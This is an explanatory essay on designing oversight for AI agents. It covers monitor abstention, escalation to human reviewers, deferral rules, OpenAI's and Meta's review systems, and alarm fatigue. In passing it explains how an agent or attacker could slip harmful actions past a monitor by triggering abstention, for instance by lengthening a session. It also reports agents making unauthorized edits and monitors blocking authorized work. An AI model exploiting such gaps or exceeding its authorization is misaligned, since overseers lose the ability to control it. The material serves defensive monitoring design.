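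Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a runtime monitor on agents that answered questions using simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. The monitor withheld an answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it withheld 33.5% of the answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same share at random would have lowered it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from picking the right answers to withhold.

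The monitor's two abstention rules performed very differently. When it abstained because of tool errors, 85% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with 56% of answers overall. When it abstained because of an unsupported number, only 24% would have been wrong, partly because the rule also flagged list numbering and parts of dates. Someone who looked only at the combined results would have kept the second rule, even though it mostly withheld good answers.

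Those figures are based on a crude text match for wrong answers. Gurram rescored 475 of the tasks with a stricter test, which checked the agent's tool calls and answers against the correct results. The monitor had abstained on 186 of these tasks, and the agent got 100 of those wrong in a separate run without the monitor. Abstaining on 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of this gap may be noise, because two identical runs of the agent disagree on about 15% of labels, but the result gives no reason to think that the monitor could pick out wrong answers. Gurram has withdrawn the claim in earlier versions of the paper that the monitor helped every model that used its tools.

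A monitor that holds an action whenever it abstains will miss fewer harmful actions even if it abstains at random. If it misses 17% of harmful actions and then starts holding a random fifth of all actions, its miss rate falls to 13.6%, though it is no better at recognizing harm. Jing and colleagues tested an extreme case, a monitor that blocked operations mostly by failing to return a usable answer. Developers should therefore publish coverage (the share of actions the monitor judges) alongside error rates, and show what the error rates would have been with random abstention.

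### What happens to the action in the meantime

When a monitor abstains, the action can run, wait or run in a reversible form. The choice depends on how often such actions are harmful, how bad the harm would be and how much waiting would delay the work. Suppose 1 in 200 of the actions on which a monitor abstains is harmful, and waiting for an answer takes 15 minutes. If a harmful action would set the work back ten hours, running the action loses 3 minutes on average, so it should run. If the setback would be 500 hours, the average loss is two and a half hours, so the action should wait. The developer has to measure the rate of harmful actions among the abstained cases, because these are probably riskier than the rest.

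OpenAI's Codex holds the action whether the review times out or ends in a denial, but it uses a different message for each. After a denial, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround, and to either find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Treating a timeout as a denial could make the agent abandon a good approach because a server was slow. Treating it as an approval would be worse, since anyone who could slow the reviewer down could get an action through.

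If actions run whenever a monitor abstains, an agent or an attacker can get a harmful action past it by causing it to abstain. For example, if the monitor abstains on transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens, they only have to make the session longer than that. Letting actions run by default is reasonable for honest mistakes with small consequences, but not for severe harms that someone might cause on purpose.

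Waiting is safer, but it can stop an unattended session for hours. It is still often better than refusing. In tests by Ji and colleagues, auto mode blocked 9% of authorized actions in low-impact settings and 35% in high-impact ones, while the share of unauthorized actions it missed fell only from 88% to 75%. They suggest requiring confirmation for high-risk actions instead of denying them.

Running the action in a reversible form often avoids the choice. An agent can move a folder to the trash instead of deleting it, save a copy of each branch before removing it, or leave an email as a draft. If restoring a backup takes ten minutes and the chance of needing to is 1 in 200, the expected delay is 3 seconds, so there is little reason to wait. This doesn't work for disclosures, because nobody can recall data that has reached an outside server.

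It also requires that undoing the change undoes the harm. Claude Code does not check edits inside the project folder and relies on version control instead. In Ji and colleagues' tests, 51 of the agent's 93 such edits were unauthorized. Many changed files that recorded the state of jobs or stored data, so the edit had the same effect as the command the classifier would have checked. Version control can restore a file, but not a job that has already stopped, and it helps only if somebody notices the change.

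## Escalation to human review

When an action can't be made reversible, somebody has to decide whether the agent should take it. Escalation hands that decision to a person or a stronger reviewer. It often follows abstention, but either can happen without the other. A monitor may assign a probability close to 1 that a command will wipe a production database and still escalate it, because only the user knows whether the database is obsolete. A monitor may also abstain without escalating if no reviewer is available, as can happen at night.

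A monitor abstains because it lacks information. Escalating to a human reviewer makes sense only if the reviewer has more information or better judgment, and if the improvement in the decision is worth the reviewer's time.

### Where a person would do better

The classic reject rule applies the same penalty for declining in every case. A fixed penalty is reasonable if whoever takes over is always right, or is wrong equally often on every kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces it with the loss that the next decision-maker would incur on that case, and calls this learning to defer. The paper proves that the classic rule is the special case in which that loss is constant.

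One example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on tumors without pigment. The classic rule would refer such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing these tumors, the model should give its own uncertain answer. If the doctor knows some other illness well, the model should refer cases of that illness to the doctor more readily than its uncertainty would suggest.

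Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all errors are equally bad. With *x* for what the model can see of the case and *c*(*x*) for the cost of asking, the model should

defer when Pr(person is right | *x*) − Pr(model is right | *x*) ≥ *c*(*x*).

If asking is free, the model defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right.

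A monitor's two kinds of error are rarely equally bad, so it should compare the expected losses from allowing, blocking and asking. In the Mozilla example, a missed problem loses two hours, a needless reversal one hour and a question 15 minutes. Suppose these losses apply to two agent actions, each with a one-in-three chance of being harmful. Allowing or blocking either one then loses 40 minutes on average. The first action deletes some branches, and the user would approve every harmless deletion and recognize 95% of the harmful ones. Asking loses 17 minutes on average, so the monitor should ask. The second runs a long, obfuscated script, and the user would approve every harmless script but recognize only 20% of the harmful ones. Asking loses 47 minutes on average, so the monitor should decide by itself or pass the script to a stronger model, even though the script has the same score as the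 branch deletion.

Both papers allow for a person who has information that the model lacks. Users often have such information about consent, since they know what they meant by "old branches", but less often about code, since they read the same script as the monitor and probably less carefully. Monitors should therefore usually send doubts about authorization to the user, and doubts about what a script does to a specialist or a stronger model.

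Mozannar and Sontag show why it can be a mistake to train the model first and only then choose when it should defer. In their toy example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only draw straight boundaries. If the model trains on both groups, it will probably classify neither well. If it learns to classify and defer at the same time, it can leave the larger group to the expert and concentrate on the smaller one. Similarly, a small monitor could specialize in the harms that people tend to miss.

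A developer needs to know what people decided in cases where the right answer is known. Approval logs record what the user chose but not whether the choice was right. Tests with planted commands show both, but the developer needs a detection rate for each kind of action, not just an average. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. They had to simulate the decision-makers in their experiments because real data was hard to get.

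### More alerts than reviewers can read

Even if a person would do better on every flagged case, there may be too many cases. The company in the first example, whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, gets 109 alerts, of which 9 are true. Suppose its reviewers have time for 40. If they choose at random, they will find

40 × 9/109 ≈ 3.3 true alerts.

Now suppose that the monitor also gives scores, and that the 20 highest-scoring alerts contain 6 of the 9 true ones. If the reviewers read those 20 and a random 20 of the other 89, they will find

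6 + 20 × 3/89 ≈ 6.7.

Without scores, reviewers would have to read 81 alerts to find as many, so ranking alerts by score helps about as much as doubling the staff.

The company still needs a default for the 69 alerts that nobody reads. About 2.3 of them correctly flag a harmful action. Letting all the flagged actions run would allow the harmful ones, while holding them all would delay about 67 harmless ones.

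The order of review should also depend on severity and on how long each case takes. If unreviewed actions run and a reviewer would catch every harmful one, the average saving from a review is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For example, a queue might contain two kinds of alert. Some have a 30% chance of losing an hour of work and take two minutes to check, so each review saves 18 minutes on average. Others have a 3% chance of losing 100 hours and take half an hour to check, so each review saves three hours. A reviewer with half an hour left can check one of the second kind, which saves 180 minutes, or fifteen of the first kind, which saves 270. If checking the second kind took only ten minutes, the reviewer should start there. Gathering evidence in advance shortens review, so a monitor that does this can change which cases are worth escalating.

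### How readily models escalate

A developer could also let the model decide when to escalate to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models make this choice. The models predicted the outcomes of recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan or whether readers would call a comment toxic. Each model then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

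If an error is *R* times as bad as an escalation, the reject rule is to act only when the chance of being right is above 1 − 1/*R*, which is 75% when *R* is 4. To find the threshold each model used, the researchers told it how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. They then fitted a line to the escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. The last column of the table gives the value of *R* that would justify this threshold.

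| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio it suits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 to 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 to 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 to 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 to 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

The prompts in this part of the study stated no costs, so a threshold of 53% is no more wrong than one of 92%. A threshold above 100% is harder to defend, because the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A team that switches models could therefore get many times more escalations, or almost none, without changing any settings.

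The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated when the prompt gave no accuracy figure. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its true average of 78%, but it was underconfident by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overconfident by up to 27 on toxic comments. The method is indirect, since a model might escalate for reasons other than doubt, and some of the escalation curves were irregular.

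Two models then got a prompt stating that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. The table gives the share of cases in which each model chose correctly between acting and escalating, given that ratio.

| Model | Baseline | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason at length. Reasoning without stated costs made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less, which canceled the benefit.

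Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen on examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. It then chose correctly in almost every test, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. But when the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4 to 1, where the exact figure matters most, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught Qwen the arithmetic, which ordinary code can do, but not how to tell when it was likely to be wrong.

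The models in this test judged their own predictions on yes-or-no questions, and a monitor judging another system's actions may behave differently. Developers can run the same test on a monitor by giving it cases of known difficulty and recording the difficulty at which it starts to escalate.

### Predicting when a model is wrong

A second model can learn to predict when the first is likely to be wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests this in content moderation. A language model labels a text or video as violating a policy, not violating it, or inconclusive. A small statistical model then estimates how likely the label is to be right, using the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and any "inconclusive" answer. If the estimate is below a threshold, a person reviews the case.

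With GPT-4o-mini labeling texts, this method escalated 148 of about 900 cases, while the best simple rule, which used the gap between the two most likely answers, escalated 331. Bachar and colleagues report that the cost fell from $132 to $38. On videos, escalations fell from 107 to 80 and the reported cost fell from $37 to $22. The method did no better than the simple rule on videos with the Qwen and Llama models.

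The dollar figures overstate the benefit of escalating because the cost formula counts the savings from each caught error twice. It leaves out the loss the error would have caused and then also subtracts that loss from the total. Under the study's assumptions, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, so the 80 video reviews cost as much as 51 undetected errors. The test set contained only 45 errors, so trusting the model every time would have been cheaper even if the reviewers had caught all of them.

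The texts give a better result. The published F1 scores imply that 105 of the 148 escalated labels were wrong and that 45 errors got through. Counted in undetected errors, and assuming that reviewers are always right, the total cost is

45 + 148 × 0.64 ≈ 140.

Trusting every label would give a total penalty of 150, and the simple rule about 245. The new method does much better than the simple rule but only slightly better than trusting every label, mostly because the study penalizes reviews so heavily. If the penalty for a review were a tenth of the penalty for an error, the new method's total would fall to about 60 with the same 148 escalations.

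The study also usefully separates two reasons for an inconclusive answer. The model can report that the evidence is insufficient, for example because a video frame is unclear, or that the policy doesn't cover the case. Bachar and colleagues propose sending the first kind to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the policy. Removing these two signals raised costs, most clearly for two of the Gemini models. A monitor of agents could likewise report gaps in its rules as well as missing evidence. If no rule covers deleting a colleague's branches, whoever writes the rules should add one so that the same question doesn't keep coming back.

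### Severity levels at OpenAI

OpenAI uses several layers of automated review before it involves people. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system, which monitors the company's models during training, testing and internal use. Small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

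If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, which makes sense when a breach could be very harmful and a pause only delays research.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a severity scale can reduce the number of cases that people might need to read. The company took 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks, had two models redo the final step of each in a simulation, and had a monitor grade the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, and level 4 is for behavior that is part of a broader misaligned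 plan.

| Severity | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | about 7,400 tasks (13.62%) | about 10,600 tasks (19.46%) |
| 3 | 34 flags (0.063%) | 73 flags (0.135%) |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

If each flag took five minutes to review, reviewing all of Astra's flags would take more than 600 hours, but reviewing only those at level 3 would take about three. The table doesn't show how many of these flags were correct, so we can't tell from it how much of that time would be well spent. Outside synthetic tests, every level-4 flag so far has been a false alarm. Paging someone for the next one can still be right because such flags are rare and the possible harm is great, though people may respond less carefully after many false alarms.

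The top of the scale depends more on the agent's intentions than on the damage. By these definitions, an agent that carelessly wipes a small test database and one that carelessly wipes the main customer database could both get a 3. A team without time to read every level-3 case would need a separate estimate of the damage to decide which to read first.

The response to an alert depends on who is using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a long-running model used inside the company. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. For outside developers who build on OpenAI's models, the company's guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review, but there is no general way to resume a conversation once the monitor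 stops it. A false alarm is therefore more disruptive for an outside developer, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for stopping than for alerting.

### Risk thresholds at Meta

Meta uses a similar approach for code changes, except that people review whatever the automated checks can't clear. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR, which Meta built because AI tools were producing code faster than people could review it. In one year, changes per developer rose by 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

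Most AI-written changes must pass several checks, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting law. A machine-learning model then ranks each change by its risk of causing a production incident, and only the safest changes continue. In some parts of the company, the cutoff is the safest 50% for automated sources with a good record and the safest 20% for others. The default for human-written changes is the safest 5%. Finally, a language model reads the code. It must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, place every part of the change in a safe category and find no sign of risk.

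When deciding whether to approve a change automatically, Meta considers the record of its source as well as the change itself. Much of the AI-written code comes from "runbooks", preset prompts that each produce one kind of change. A runbook qualifies for automatic approval only if it has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reverted its changes. Meta also caps how many changes each runbook can merge in a day, which limits the damage if a trusted runbook starts to fail.

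Setting the cutoff by rank lets Meta control how many changes people have to read, but it doesn't show how likely the riskiest approved change is to cause an incident.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Their median review time was 35% shorter than that of changes people reviewed.

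The safety figures are encouraging but don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it selects changes that already look safe. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that rate, a flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before anyone reviews either. To measure the effect of the review itself, Meta would have to have people also review a random sample of the changes that RADAR approves.

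Meta checked whether people would have done better. According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Learning to defer requires this comparison, although the experts made it in hindsight.

Meta also relaxed one cutoff from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. RADAR then approved about 60% of eligible changes. The paper doesn't report the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates for the two periods, so the effect of relaxing the cutoff is unclear.

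When a person writes a change that passes RADAR's first set of checks, they can land it immediately and a colleague reviews it later. If the change also passes a stricter set, it needs no human review. Later review suits agent actions that are easy to undo, as long as the reviewer gets to them before other work depends on the result.

OpenAI and Meta both rely partly on AI models to decide which cases people see. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against letting a language model make the final decision if it reads the same untrusted content as the agent. An attacker could plant text that causes the model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk, and nobody would review it. AWS recommends that fixed rules decide, with the model's rating as an optional input. RADAR's fixed exclusions partly meet this recommendation, because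 its language model's confidence rating cannot override them.

### What a reviewer needs to receive

AWS warns that if reviewers see only the proposed action, their review becomes a formality. It recommends also showing them the agent's reasoning, the relevant data sources and the possible consequences, with the key factors highlighted. All of this should appear where they approve or deny the request.

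For the branch deletion, the reviewer should get the exact command, the user's words ("clean up old branches") and the list of branches the command matches. If three of the fourteen branches hold unmerged work, the request should list those first, along with who wrote the work and whether anyone has a copy. The request should also give a specific reason for the escalation, such as "The user may have meant only local branches", which the user can confirm or correct in seconds, rather than "high risk", which would leave them to work out the problem. The reviewer also needs choices besides yes and no, such as deleting only the eleven merged branches or backing up all fourteen first.

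A persuasive explanation from the agent could mislead a human reviewer as well as a monitor, so the escalation request can begin with the facts the monitor checked and label the agent's explanation as the agent's own. Whether to include a numerical score depends on how reviewers interpret such scores.

OpenAI's alerts to outside developers identify the request and may give a category of concern, but they don't include a transcript or a full report. Developers have to find the rest in their own records, so they need to have kept the agent's tool calls. They also have to check what the agent has already done, because an action may finish before the alert arrives. OpenAI cautions that even when an alert reports that a pause was successfully registered, this doesn't confirm that the agent stopped.

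### When nobody answers

Every escalation needs a deadline and a default action if nobody answers by then. AWS suggests handling unanswered requests by notifying a second reviewer, escalating to management or falling back on a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. A second reviewer helps most if they are available at different times from the first. If each reviewer answers in time in 80% of cases and their absences are unrelated, 4% of requests go unanswered, but the figure is closer to 20% if both are asleep at the same hours.

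When a reviewer doesn't respond, it is sometimes right to let the action proceed. After RADAR approves an AI-written change, it waits for a set period, then lands the change unless a person has rejected it. OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts is the opposite: the activity should stop unless someone clears it. Both rules are sensible, because RADAR's changes have already passed several checks and engineers can revert them, while a security breach may be impossible to undo. A company can choose the default for each kind of action in advance and state it in the review request, so that the reviewer knows what will happen if they don't reply.

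An approval that arrives late may be out of date. Suppose a user approves the deletion of fourteen branches two hours after the agent asked, and a colleague has since added new work to one of them. The approval was for the branches as they were when the agent asked, so the system should check that the command and its targets are unchanged before deleting anything, and ask again if they aren't.

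## Alarm fatigue in hospitals, security centers and agent approvals

Escalation helps only if the person receiving the request still pays attention. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a case, made public in 2010, in which a patient at an American hospital died after a cardiac arrest. The bedside monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms beforehand, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

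Alarm fatigue means that people respond less to alarms as they receive more of them, most of them false or unimportant. They may respond late, ignore the alarm or switch it off. If the alarm is a request for approval, they may approve it without reading it.

The possible causes call for different remedies. If there are more alarms than anyone has time to check, the organization needs fewer alarms or more staff. If the alarms have a low predictive value, people learn to expect nothing when they check, and the detector has to improve. If the same alarm keeps returning after somebody has dealt with it, software can prevent the repeats by remembering the answer. An alarm may also interrupt work that seems more urgent. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton et al., 2026), one participant described opening a patient's chart with a specific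 goal and having no interest in the unrelated alert that popped up. The paper concludes that these causes interact and that no single remedy will address them all.

### Answering alarms as often as they are true

In laboratory experiments, people tend to answer alarms about as often as the alarms prove true. If 30% of the alarms are real, people answer roughly 30% of all alarms. Psychologists call this probability matching. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) suggests that it may help explain why doctors override so many computer alerts.

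Matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the example of two buttons, one that wins 70% of the time and one that wins 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time, while pressing it on 70% of tries and the other button on the rest wins only 58%. Similarly, if one alarm with an 8% chance of being real is worth checking, so is every other alarm with the same chance.

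Matching would make reviewers miss most of the harmful actions that a monitor of agents flags. In the first example, a company's monitor raises 109 alerts a day, 9 of them true. A reviewer who matches would open about 9 alerts. If the reviewer can't tell beforehand which are true, those 9 would contain 0.7 true ones on average. The monitor alone catches 90% of the harmful actions, but together with the reviewer it would catch about 7%.

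A monitor that flags fewer harmful actions could then help the reviewer find more of them. Suppose a higher threshold catches only 6 of the 10 harmful actions but flags 0.1% of the harmless ones instead of 1%. The reviewer now gets 16 alerts, opens 6 and finds a little over 2 real ones on average, three times as many as before. But when harm is rare, a large share of alerts will be real only if the false-positive rate is very low.

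People probably don't match this mechanically. The paper with the button example disputes that matching is people's default, and outside the laboratory people can usually see something about an alarm before deciding whether to answer it. The calculation is best read as a warning against judging a monitor by its own error rates when a person has to act on its alerts.

False alarms may also make true alarms less useful. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a laboratory study published in 2026, an early warning sound helped people spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner, even when only 80% of the warnings were reliable. In a second experiment, where the errors included false alarms, the warnings gave no benefit at any level of reliability. The two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not fully explain the result.

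### Bedside alarms

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days in 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients, whose monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

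Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 audible alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heartbeat produced only a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads, accounted for 45% of these alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false.

The false alarm rate varied widely by type of alarm. Only 32% of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. Developers of agent monitors could likewise measure predictive value separately for each rule. Otherwise, people may distrust a reliable rule about leaked passwords because another rule, about file deletions, raises many false alarms.

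Many of the true alarms didn't call for treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, monitors sounded 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, which is when guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have avoided the other 156 alarms but delayed help in all 12 emergencies. Waiting 10 seconds would have avoided 143 alarms and still left staff 20 seconds to reach the patients in danger before the 30-second mark.

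Other alarms repeated what the staff already knew. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat with an average rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that such a monitor should show the average rate and prompt staff to decide whether to raise the limit.

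They also found that better use of evidence the monitor already had could have prevented many false alarms. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one of the monitor's seven leads clearly showed a heartbeat. Raising the threshold would have been the wrong remedy in those cases, because it would also have silenced some true alarms.

### Do false alarms slow nurses down?

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015) compared how quickly nurses responded to an alarm with how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. Nonactionable alarms were those that were false or needed no response. Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and measured how long a nurse took to enter or look into a room after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was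 already there. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward were nonactionable.

| Nonactionable alarms in the past two hours | Intensive care, modeled response (minutes) | Ward, modeled response (minutes) | Ward, observed median (minutes) | Ward, time until nurses had answered 75% (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
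| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

The modeled response times roughly double on the ward and triple in intensive care. The observed median on the ward, however, was lowest after 80 or more nonactionable alarms, even though nurses took almost an hour or longer to respond to a quarter of the alarms in that group. An average or median response time can therefore miss the long delays that matter most.

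The group with 80 or more contained only 58 alarms on the ward and 27 in intensive care. The study was also too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A very sick patient may set off more alarms and keep the nurse busy with other tasks, which would slow responses even if the nurse trusted every alarm.

A larger study by Bonafide's group made some of these adjustments, and the effect disappeared. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the researchers filmed the care of 100 children, whose monitors produced 11,745 alarms, only 50 of them actionable. The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, but several other things did:

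| Circumstance | Response time (minutes) | Comparison (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | 10.4 for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 | 10.6 for more than two patients |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 | 8.8 for a year or more |
| Earlier alarms that needed intervention | 5.5 | 10.7 without them |
| Family absent from the room | 6.3 | 11.7 with family present |

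The earlier study may have mistaken the effects of workload for alarm fatigue. Alternatively, these nurses may have learned long before the filming began that most alarms need no action. When only about 1 alarm in 235 needs action, an experienced nurse learns very little from two more hours of false alarms. New nurses responded faster, which fits this explanation, although they may just be more cautious.

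The nurses responded faster when an alarm was more likely to matter and more slowly when a parent was there to watch the child. On either reading, some of what hospitals call alarm fatigue is therefore a reasonable way to divide scarce time among unreliable alarms. In *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, a 2026 interview study, nurses also described putting emergency patients' alarms first when short of staff. This is risky because an alarm that looks unimportant is occasionally real.

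### Repeated alerts in medical records

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate two explanations for alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which people receive too much uninformative material to pick out what matters. The other is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect because people have seen it many times. Removing useless alerts should help if the problem is overload, while changing how an old alert looks might be enough if it is desensitization.

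Researchers studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and 2013. The clinicians' software produced about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders, and almost a third of the drug warnings, repeated an alert the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

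Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. On these figures, a clinician for whom 30% of reminders are repeats would have an acceptance rate about a third lower than one for whom 10% are. The number of patients and visits made no measurable difference.

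The evidence for desensitization was weak. The researchers followed six new reminders over time, and only one showed an early peak and then a decline. It was a flu-vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

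The results for drug warnings were less clear because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for the rate to fall. Once clinicians had overridden a drug warning, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient. These repeat overrides could be careless, but they could also be correct, because a doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has no reason to decide differently at the next renewal. The study didn't check which overrides were justified, so its acceptance rates are only an indirect measure of how carefully clinicians read the alerts.

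An agent monitor can produce the same kind of redundant request. After a user has approved a specific command on a specific folder, asking again an hour later is useful only if the folder, the command or the evidence has changed.

### Attempts to reduce hospital alarms

Hospitals can easily remove many alarms, but it is harder to show that doing so is safe. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis of stored data that found that waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 could cut alarms by 70%. The analysis had no data on how the longer wait would affect patients. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of these short alarms, but some of them may have signaled a real problem.

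New wearable monitors haven't solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from these devices. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some hospitals, staff ignored the alarms or deliberately turned them off.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes three proposals for medication alerts: grading them by importance, requiring clinicians to give a reason before overriding a serious one, and using machine learning to hide those that a particular prescriber usually dismisses. Each has proved feasible at single sites, which is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. The third is also risky because a prescriber who wrongly dismisses one kind of warning would train the software to stop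 showing it.

### False alarms in security centers

Companies have a similar problem with alerts about cyberattacks. Analysts in a security operations center (SOC) read alerts from tools that monitor a company's computers and network. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 115 million alerts from one center over four years, about 79,000 a day. According to SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which a vendor sponsored, a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need almost 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each.

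Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security centers and interviewed 21 from seven centers. Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and only 2 disagreed. The 99% in the title is one analyst's figure, not a measured rate for the industry, and the analyst added that the team still has to look at every alert. One other respondent reported 1 real threat in 100 alerts, and another reported 50 in 200.

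In the interviews, "false positive" covered two things. In a false alarm, the tool reports something that didn't happen. In what analysts call a benign trigger, the tool detects what it was designed to detect, but the organization has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a tool may report outdated versions of Java that a company keeps because its older systems need them. Analysts attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

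A benign trigger resembles a risky agent action that the user has authorized. Better detection can't remove such alerts, because the detection is already right. The analysts lacked information about the organization. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another spent time on a suspicious connection between two companies, then found that one had recently bought the other. Alahmadi and colleagues therefore recommend that tools provide such context with the alarm.

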